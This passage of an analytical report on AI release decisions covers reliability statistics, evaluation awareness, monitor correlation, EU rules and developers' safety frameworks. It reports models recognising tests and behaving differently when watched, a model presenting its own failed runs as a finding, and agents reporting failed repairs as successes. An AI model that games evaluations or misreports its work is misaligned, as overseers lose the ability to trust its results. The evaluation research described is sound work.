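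Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable fix was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but in the news job it left an 8-point gap with Opus 4.6.

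These gaps do not predict how a billing team would behave, because both jobs forced a conflict between safety and business goals, which many real jobs do not, and all the models came from one company. The model that labeled the transcripts for signs of diffused responsibility also had access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its labels. But the gaps are large enough to show that a single agent's safety results should not count for a team until someone has tested the team.

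NASA's handbook would lead to the same conclusion, because it lowers the rating of a unit whose parts have never worked together, even if every part has a high rating. The size of the drop depends on how complicated the connections are. In an AI team, the parts may all be copies of one model, with only the way they divide the work being new.

### Fine-tuning and new versions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's payroll rules. This is more like changing a program's code than changing its settings, so under the ECSS approach the model would lose its old level.

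An engineer who rewrites one function in a program can often work out which other functions depend on it and test those. The effects of fine-tuning are harder to trace because it changes weights that the model also uses for everything else it does, so training on payroll rules could affect how it responds to a request to hide an error. Changes can also interact, as they did in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. After fine-tuning, a developer should repeat the general safety tests as well as the tests of the new skill.

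A new version of a model usually involves much more training than that. Developers often support an upgrade with benchmark scores, but two models with the same score can perform very differently at work. The research group Epoch AI tests how well models do jobs its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the 11 tasks in the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the graders applied the standards they use for employees, and that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand a task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65%.

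A month later, Epoch published results for their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

If Epoch used similar tasks and grading in both rounds, one upgrade brought a large improvement and the other brought none. With so few tasks, a handful of unusually good or bad results could account for much of the 17-point gap. The result is still a good reason not to assume two models are interchangeable just because their overall scores match.

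Scores for particular kinds of work are more informative than overall scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software benchmarks Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A company choosing a coding agent would want the software scores, but it would still have to test both models on its own code.

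Evidence of known faults is worth carrying forward to the next version. In a pilot experiment for Epoch, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A developer could give the next version the same experiment and see whether it notices the mistake.

Findings that a model can't do something dangerous carry over much less reliably. A developer who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures against the AI Security Institute's network would have released its successors with a false idea of what they could do.

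### The European Union's rule on similar models

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers a formal way to rely on an earlier model. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, and the Code's safety chapter sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer may argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer must make this argument separately for each risk, such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control, and explain to the EU's AI Office how both models meet the Code's criteria.

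The status mainly reduces outside scrutiny. Developers normally have to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, but not for a risk on which the model has this status. If the model has the status for every risk the developer identified, the developer can skip the updated report that it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that the status can exempt a developer from having outsiders evaluate the model. The measure that requires developers to run their own evaluations contains no such exemption.

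There is a good case for the provision, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models and their time is better spent on a powerful new model than on a slightly smaller version of an old one. But the same article describes similarity as depending partly on comparable benchmark performance, and the Epoch results show that models that tie on benchmarks can still differ considerably. Epoch measured the quality of office work, so its results are only indirect evidence about cyberattacks or weapons, and benchmarks designed for a specific risk may be a better guide. Still, if a developer wrongly judges two models to be similar, the outsiders who might have noticed the mistake will have less access.

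The Code is stricter about changes to a model that is already on sale. Developers must update their report if they have reason to believe that a change has seriously weakened their case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools, more computing power at the time of use, and new ways of building the model into other products. If developers make such a change deliberately, they must complete a new full risk assessment before offering the changed model.

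The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold. This is close to the statement of limits the Ariane inquiry called for. For example, if a safety case depends on a person approving every change, the developer should write that down, so that anyone who later proposes removing the approval step can see what else has to change.

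According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

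### Differences that nobody can list

The heritage rule works best when engineers can describe how the new setting differs from the old one. Mars has weaker gravity than Earth, a thinner atmosphere and different terrain, and the engineers who developed terrain-relative navigation could simulate a landing there before they attempted one. Even the failure of Ariane 5 fits this pattern. The trajectory was known before launch, the missing test was technically feasible, and the engineers could have foreseen the problem by connecting two facts that the project already had.

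Nobody can write a complete description of how people will use a general-purpose model. Users find new uses for it, connect it to software the developer has never seen and phrase requests in ways no tester tried. The developer can list its own changes, such as adding a tool, but not everything users will do with that tool. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could make tests an even poorer guide to how the model behaves in use.

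An AI model's assumptions are also harder to find than those in the Ariane software. The Ariane engineers could have read the code and found a conversion with an upper limit, but developers can't read a model's weights to learn that, for example, it works only if its instructions do not contradict each other. They have to infer such limits from failures, so they will not find a limit that no test has reached.

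The most practical response is to narrow the use until someone can describe it. For example, engineers can compare a coding agent's environment with their test setup if the agent works on two named programs, has fixed tools and cannot send messages outside the company. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* similarly suggests documenting how an evaluation's test environment differs from the real one. For a public chatbot, such a document would always be incomplete, and the developer should expect evidence from old uses to be less informative about new ones.

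### A checklist for changes

Before reusing a rating, a developer can write down what changed, which evidence depended on it and what needs retesting. The checklist below does this for the coding agent and also lists what can be kept. Developers can often keep more than they would expect from the old rating. For example, a collection of planted faults can be used to test the next version even if none of the old scores still count.

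| What changed | Evidence that no longer counts | Evidence that probably survives | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | How often the old users caught bad changes, and success rates on the tasks they chose | Tests of the agent's own work on tasks that have not changed | How often the new users catch planted faults, and success on the requests they really make |
| Tools or permissions | Any absence of harm that the agent had no means to cause | Evidence of skills that do not depend on the new access | The whole system with its new access, in a copy where it can do damage safely |
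| One agent becomes a team | Safety results for a single agent on a whole job | Evidence that one agent can do each separate part | The full team on whole jobs, with faults planted where two agents' work meets |
| Fine-tuning | Scores for the old model, including those for behavior unrelated to the new training | Test cases and known weaknesses | General safety tests as well as the new skill |
| New version | Findings that the old model could not do something dangerous, and operators' sense of when it fails | Test cases and known weaknesses | The job itself, dangerous capabilities with ample time and tools, and operators' ability to spot new kinds of mistakes |

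Evidence of a fault should survive a change more easily than evidence that a fault is absent. If testers found that the old model sometimes reported a failed repair as a success, the developer should assume that the new model does the same until tests show otherwise. The developer should not assume that the new model is free of this fault just because the old one never showed it.

The company that wants a new model and a new job for its agent should make the two changes separately. It could first run the new model on a copy of the billing software, where the company has a year of results for comparison, and only then move the agent to payroll. If it made both changes at once and the agent made mistakes, the engineers would not know whether the model or the payroll software was the cause.

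## Working out how much tests and failure-free use can show

A coding agent that has repaired billing software for 365 nights without making a harmful change may still have a failure rate well above zero. If the trials resemble future use, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the result of one trial gives no information about the next. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier a long clean run would have to be. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of *p* for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

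(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Cook (2010) derives the rule this way in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* and applies it to a proofreader who has found no typos in the first few pages of a book. Doctors use it too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. If all 30 patients have survived a new operation, for example, the surgeon still can't rule out a death rate of 9%.

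| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The first three limits come from the exact equation, because 3/*n* is too rough when *n* is small. All the limits are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower.

For the billing agent, 365 clean nights give an upper limit of about 0.8% per night on the rate of harmful changes. At that limit, another 365 nights would bring about three harmful changes. A clean record of any length likewise allows for about three failures over the next period of the same length.

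Whether a limit on the failure rate is low enough depends on how often people will use the system. A developer who has run 3,000 tests without a failure can put the limit at 0.1%. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked one question a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would have meant 500,000 bad answers a week.

### What one landing on Mars can prove

Terrain-relative navigation, a landing system, reached TRL 9 after guiding one rover to the surface of Mars. Based on that single success, the upper limit on its failure probability is 95% (at 95% confidence), because a system that fails 19 times out of 20 still has a 5% chance of succeeding on one attempt.

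Nobody thinks the system is that bad, because NASA's confidence came from engineering models that had predicted the results of earlier tests, not from counting landings. Beauchamp and Frerking describe three grades of analysis at NASA. The lowest may use rules of thumb and predict performance at a single design point. The highest covers nearly all the relevant parameters and the connections between parts, and engineers have checked it against both tests and other models and found little remaining uncertainty. A successful landing is much stronger evidence when it agrees with such an analysis than on its own. To get the limit down to 10% by landings alone, NASA would have needed 29 successes in a row.

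AI developers can seldom make such predictions, so they have to rely much more on counting. That makes it important to check whether the assumptions behind the count are true.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer wrote 30 scenarios and produced 3,000 tests by changing the names and numbers in them. If those details never change how the model handles a scenario, the tests count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

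It also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the software or person grading the tests catches only half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles, to 0.2% for 3,000 tests with no observed failures. The problem is worse for records of ordinary use, which often nobody grades. The billing agent's clean year is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed a harmful change.

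The most demanding assumption is that the trials represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers could not test a program in one environment and use the results to calculate its reliability in another. Engineers did not even know how to measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software.

Suppose that 3,000 clean tests cover 99% of what users will ask, and that nothing is known about the other 1%. In the worst case the system always fails there, so the limit for all use is

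0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

If the developer ran a thousand times as many tests of the same kind, three million in all, without a failure, the first term would be close to zero. The second term would not change, so the limit would fall only to about 1.0%.

By contrast, 300 tests without a failure, all drawn from the neglected 1%, would bring the limit back to about 0.1%. That is a large improvement for little testing, but the developer has to know what is in that 1%, such as requests about payroll. With a public chatbot, the developer doesn't know, and the figure of 1% is a guess. The remaining option is to keep the system out of untested situations.

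The developer has no evidence about the untested part, so the overall limit has to allow for the system always failing there. If the developer could show that it fails there at most 10% of the time, the overall limit would fall to about 0.2%.

### Proving ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the limits of counting failure-free hours long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

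Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so engineers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

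Extrapolating from how fast a program improves as engineers fix its bugs may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The worst bugs tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it helps less.

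Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

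The same problem arises when a developer adds a second AI model to monitor the first. Suppose the billing agent makes a harmful change on one night in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the faults that testers plant. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected harmful change in 100,000 nights. But if the two models learned from similar data, the monitor may miss the same mistakes that the agent makes, and in the worst case the rate stays at one in 1,000. The developer therefore needs to measure how often the monitor catches the agent's own mistakes.

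Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone who starts with no opinion about a system, if it has run for *t* hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without failing. An engineer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe a billion of them first, or start with strong and well-founded reasons for confidence.

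They found that a developer's past successes justify only limited confidence in its next product. For someone with no prior opinion, *n* successes in *n* earlier products give an expected probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will succeed. A company that has released five safe models could claim a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that its sixth will be safe. That figure is probably too high, because it treats the new model as another product of the same kind, while a frontier model usually has abilities that its predecessors lacked.

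### Later replies

Butler and Finelli noted an exception to these arguments for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would shrink to 16 days. Coding agents allow much less of a speedup, since testing one on a night's work can take most of a night.

Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Ashmore worried that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured it.

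Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also wrote that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers know about similar systems, and they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate much longer tests, but the main doubt had become whether the simulation and the software that grades the results were reliable. They still thought that some systems had requirements that engineers could not demonstrate before use.

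Most mistakes an AI model makes don't need to be as rare as one in a billion, but those that cause severe harm do need to be extremely rare. To show by testing alone that a widely used agent causes a disaster in no more than one in 100 million jobs, a developer would need 300 million representative tests without a disaster. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, those tests would cost about $50 billion. A developer can realistically make such a claim only if something besides the number of tests supports it, such as permissions that prevent the agent from causing the disaster.

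### Systems that can recognize a test

A solar panel's output depends on the light, temperature and pressure around it, so if a vacuum chamber reproduces these accurately, the panel will perform as it would in orbit. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, which may include signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy simulated company or a task that resembles a published benchmark. Models learn to recognize such signs and can act differently when they find them. One sign can therefore make the results misleading, even if the test copies a real job almost perfectly.

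*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, explains that this awareness can bias test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that real behavior is always worse than tested behavior by some fixed amount.

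According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could tell records of tests from records of real use better than chance, though the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. Models have become much more capable since then.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the internal activity of six models whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would give the test prompt the higher score more than 70% of the time at the layer where it worked best in each model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but a probe can't establish that a model uses it when deciding what to do.

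Telling a model that it is dealing with real users does not remove its suspicion that it is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%. With no instruction, their estimates were similar or higher, so they did not assume by default that a conversation was real.

### Evidence from OpenAI's recent models

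A test of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI described in September 2026 shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make a good result ambiguous. According to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical review of the company's evidence, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set called ExploitGym and planted a forbidden shortcut in the test software. GPT-6 Astra never tried to take the shortcut, while OpenAI's Sol model took it most of the time. But in at least half the cases, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

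The clean result might mean that GPT-6 Astra respects limits better than Sol, or that it suspected a trap. Because the model reasoned about grades, the test is much less informative about jobs in which it sees no sign of a grader, though that reasoning does not prove that it would have cheated if it had not suspected a test.

According to Forkast, Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organization, found a similar rate, detecting evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI later expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

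OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the main findings that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

Mowshowitz argues that similar scores indicate a decline, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be too strong, since a model that more often recognizes tests could behave just as well in real use. But the same score is weaker evidence for a model that does so.

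### Discounting the tests that a model recognizes

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure and the developer finds signs that it recognized 80% of them. If the developer discounts those, 600 tests remain, and the limit rises from 0.1% to

3/600 = 0.5%

This is the same limit the developer would have had after running only 600 tests, none of which the model recognized. It is cautious in one respect, because the model might have behaved identically in many of the tests it recognized. The developer could check this by running pairs of tests that differ only in the detail that reveals the test to the model. If the model behaves the same way in both, the developer has less reason to discount the recognized tests.

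In another respect, 0.5% may be too optimistic. A model is probably more likely to recognize a dramatic test, such as one that offers it a chance to cheat, than a routine request to fix a date format. The 600 remaining tests might then contain no difficult situations. If such situations make up 1% of real use, that 1% is effectively untested, and the limit becomes 0.99 × 0.5% + 1%, or about 1.5%. Developers should therefore report how many unrecognized tests remain for each kind of risk as well as in total.

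It is also difficult to count the tests that the model recognized as tests, because most methods look for places where the model writes that it may be in one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a language model called Beam, warns that a model can be aware of a test without saying so. If the model mentions being tested in 80% of the transcripts, the developer should discount at least that share, assuming the detector raises no false alarms.

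### Measuring recognition and suppressing it

The Beam team compared safety evaluations with real traffic by measuring how often the model mentioned being tested in each. Another AI model searched the responses for these remarks. The comparison is more useful than the rate in tests alone, because a model that mentions testing equally often in both settings may also behave the same way in both, whereas one that does so only in tests is distinguishing them from real use. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the evaluations as in real traffic, except in the jailbreak tests, in which people try to talk a model out of its restrictions.

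That result is moderately encouraging for the other tests but a warning about the jailbreak tests, which the developer could make more realistic. It can't rule out that the model recognized tests without saying so, so a developer would also want to probe the model's internal activity.

Probes could also help developers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers would find the internal activity associated with this recognition, reduce it while the model retakes the test, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the original score was probably too favorable. If its behavior doesn't change, developers can be somewhat more confident in the score, but only if they removed the recognition. A probe that ranks only 70% of pairs correctly would not reliably identify the activity they need to reduce.

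*Xeno-Interpretability* suggests that evaluation awareness may be several partly related phenomena rather than one property. If so, engineers could suppress one form and leave another in place. Changing a model's internal activity can also impair it in unrelated ways, so engineers should compare the results with those of random changes of the same size. Otherwise, they might mistake the effects of ordinary damage for how the model really behaves.

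### Building tests from real use

Developers can also make tests harder to recognize by building them from real conversations. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that OpenAI published in June. Before releasing a new model, the company has it respond to past conversations, with measures to protect users' privacy. Staff can then estimate how often the model will misbehave after launch. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the tools' responses so that the model can't affect live systems.

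OpenAI reported that the method improved its estimates of risk for several GPT-5 models and made the models less likely to recognize that they were being evaluated. It also helped staff find a problem they called "calculator hacking" before release. This is better evidence than a realistic appearance alone, because OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what happened after launch.

The method comes closer than any invented scenario to meeting Littlewood and Strigini's condition that test cases match real use, but it matches only past use. People will ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one, and the records won't include those requests. Long conversations are also harder to replay, because once the new model gives a different answer, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense.

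The rule of three also applies to replays. If a dangerous kind of request appears once in a million conversations, a random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain none. Developers can search the records for such requests and test the model on them separately, if they then weight the results by how rare the requests are. They still have to write tests for dangers that no user has yet brought up, which are likely to be the easiest for a model to recognize as tests.

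## Combining the two ratings into a release decision

Suppose a coding agent has reached readiness level 8 for repairing billing software overnight but only Trust Readiness Level (TrRL) 4, because testers have accepted its work but no operator has judged it yet. Hobbs and colleagues gave no rule for turning the two ratings into a decision. With a release threshold of 6, the agent passes if the developer averages the ratings (6) and fails if the developer uses the lower one (4). Whether the agent gets into live software therefore depends on which rule the developer chooses, even though the evidence is the same.

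### Why averaging the levels fails

Readiness and trust levels are ranks with no fixed distance between one level and the next, so an average of the two ratings depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels.

The coding agent, rated 8 for readiness and 4 for trust, averages 6, which puts it ahead of a rival rated 6 and 5, which averages 5.5. If a committee renumbered both scales to mark level 5 as a big step, so that 5 became 7, 6 became 8 and so on up to 11, the levels would keep their order and nobody would have learned anything new about either agent. But the coding agent would now have 10 and 4, which average 7, and the renumbering alone would put it behind the rival, whose 8 and 7 average 7.5.

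Taking the minimum avoids this problem, since the rival ranks higher under both numberings. NASA's weakest-link rule rates a system by its lowest-rated part, which works because engineers rate every part on the same scale. The minimum is less reliable across two axes because it treats TrRL 4 as equal to readiness level 4. If the committee merged the two trust levels that only designers judge, TrRL 4 would become TrRL 3, and the first agent's minimum would drop from 4 to 3 without any change in the agent.

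It is safer not to combine the numbers at all. The developer sets one bar for readiness, *r*, and another for trust, *t*, and releases the system only if

readiness ≥ *r* and trust ≥ *t*

When each axis has its own minimum rating, renumbering an axis changes the rating and the minimum together, so the decision stays the same. The two minimums can differ. An agent whose mistakes are easy to undo might need a readiness rating of 7 and a trust rating of 5, while one that can spend money might need a trust rating of 8.

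### Caps and blocking conditions

Some composite scores try to get the convenience of a single number without letting a strong rating hide a weak one. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes scoring an agent from 0 to 100 on its tested behavior (*E*), the quality of its instructions and tools (*Q*), its compliance with rules (*C*) and the organization's control over it (*G*). With equal weights, the raw score is the geometric mean:

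(*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

A geometric mean penalizes a low score more than an ordinary average does, but not enough. An agent with scores of 95, 90, 85 and 20 has an ordinary average of 72.5 and a geometric mean of about 62. It would pass a threshold of 60 even though its score of 20 means that hardly anyone is in control of it. On the two-axis scale, a readiness rating of 9 and a trust rating of 4 have a geometric mean of 6.

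Bousetouane therefore adds a list of "hard blocks", such as a prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence. Any one of them caps the final score just below the score needed for review. If review requires a 60 and the cap is 1 point lower, an agent with a raw score of 88 and a critical safety failure would get a 59. That looks like a near miss, so a developer should report "blocked" and the reason instead of the number.

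Bousetouane's rule, under which missing evidence blocks release until someone supplies it, suits a release gate much better than the rule Vasquez and colleagues use. They also cap a system's level, but missing information doesn't trigger a cap. For example, unclear legal rights to the training data would lower the level, but a description that didn't mention legal rights would not. That is reasonable for rating projects from short written descriptions, but in a release gate it would reward a developer for skipping a test it expected to fail.

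Even a rule about missing evidence works only for evidence that someone has thought to require. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so the rule would have helped only if the required evidence had included sycophancy.

There is limited evidence that Bousetouane's scores predict failures in real use. The validation covered healthcare and finance, with three levels of agent capability and two levels of context quality. Agents with lower scores failed more often on tests that weren't used in the scoring. But those tests came from the same software that produces the scores, and Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company behind it. Nobody has shown that high-scoring agents cause fewer incidents once deployed. The case for blocking conditions doesn't depend on such evidence, because high scores can offset a low one in any average.

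Blocks have a cost of their own. If a gate has ten independent conditions and each wrongly stops a safe model 5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A team will soon start waiving the conditions if it sees them block two out of five safe products. It would be better to keep the list of conditions short, reserve it for severe harms, and decide before testing when a failed test may be repeated with new cases.

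### Neither axis measures severity

Under the STAR definitions, developers quantify the risks at readiness level 7, but no level depends on how large those risks are. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce risk matrices from the US military and NASA and suggest testing a system more rigorously when a mission can tolerate less risk, but they did not include this advice in the levels.

A risk matrix shows how to combine ranks without arithmetic, because its designers choose a verdict for every cell. In the military matrix, a hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if it is likely to happen at some point in an item's life, a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible, and a medium risk if it is so improbable that people can assume it won't happen. The risk never drops below medium unless engineers eliminate the hazard. For an AI developer, this is an argument for taking away a permission instead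 of adding another warning to the agent's instructions, because an agent that can't reach the payment system can't empty the account, however badly it behaves.

AI developers shouldn't copy these matrices unchanged. The military probability categories refer to the life of a single item, such as one aircraft, while an AI developer has to count harm across all users. NASA's lowest probability band runs from 0 to 20%, so a one-in-six chance of disaster gets the same rating as a one-in-a-billion chance. The military's top severity category doesn't distinguish an accident that kills one person from one that kills thousands.

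The military standard also classifies software by combining severity with how much control the software has, from no control that affects safety to full autonomy. This is closer to what a release decision needs, because the same mistake matters more when nobody can step in before it takes effect.

A developer can use severity and control to set the trust bar *t* for each use before anyone rates the model, but it should not use probability in this step. Lowering the bar because a disaster seems unlikely would assume what the trust rating is supposed to establish.

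### When low trust is a reason to withhold

A docking satellite with high readiness and low trust falls in the under-confident corner of the STAR diagram. The result is mostly a missed benefit, and the obvious remedy is to show operators more evidence.

A frontier model can also be in that corner because distrust of it is reasonable. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's simulated network in all 12 of its runs, which shows high readiness for breaking into unmonitored networks. A person who doubts that the public version's safeguards would stop an attacker is under-confident only if there is good evidence that the safeguards hold. A developer who took the corner's label at face value would try to persuade the doubters when it should be improving the safeguards.

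The satellite needs only one readiness rating because it has one job that everybody wants it to do well, and the level of trust required stays about the same as its docking improves. With a dangerous capability, the level of trust required rises as the model gets better. A model can therefore improve on every capability test and become less suitable for release if the evidence for trusting it has not improved as fast.

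### Capability thresholds and safeguards

The leading developers' safety frameworks turn this into conditional rules. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two such thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before the model was deployed. A model at "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI required safeguards during development as well. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before the general release of a model that had reached one, the company would review a written case that its safeguards had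 made the risk acceptable. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Rules of this form avoid the problem with averaging, because a model's excellent coding can't offset weak safeguards. They also set a higher bar for greater danger. But they were written for a few kinds of severe harm, so a developer still has to set its own trust bar for less severe failures, such as an agent paying the wrong supplier.

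The hardest question for any such framework is what to do when the safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic used to have a commitment for that case. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. He says version 3 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also says Anthropic created a weaker compliance framework alongside the policy, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

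Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a careful company influences the rest of the industry much more if it stays at the frontier. A company that stopped alone might lose its customers to a less careful competitor. Thresholds written years in advance can also prove badly drawn. Anthropic has still held back when it saw a reason to, and Amodei's examples of costly safety decisions include a delay to its Mythos model.

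A commitment to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest motive to find a reason to continue. Under the new policy, Anthropic still publishes risk reports, so outsiders can criticize its reasoning, but they can no longer tell beforehand which finding would make it stop. The policy is therefore a weaker release gate, even if Anthropic's managers make every decision well.

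Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer measure how capable it was, and Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

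By August, Anthropic still rated this risk as low but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a reader comparing it with the previous report has to check whether the thresholds are the same. METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive other data for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

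Those two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a threshold is of little use if careful people with good access aren't sure whether a model has crossed it. When the tests stop being informative, the cautious course is to treat the threshold as crossed and put the safeguards in place. The developer may end up with safeguards the model didn't need, but leaving out necessary ones could be far worse.

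A rating that relies on a safeguard also needs recent evidence that the safeguard is running. The same security commentary reports that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, which it had not noticed earlier. The gap led the company to revise one of its chemical and biological risk ratings for the worse.

### Trust that depends on what a model can't do

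A developer may trust a model partly because it isn't capable enough to do much harm. That trust weakens as the model becomes more capable, so it may not be possible to separate readiness from trust.

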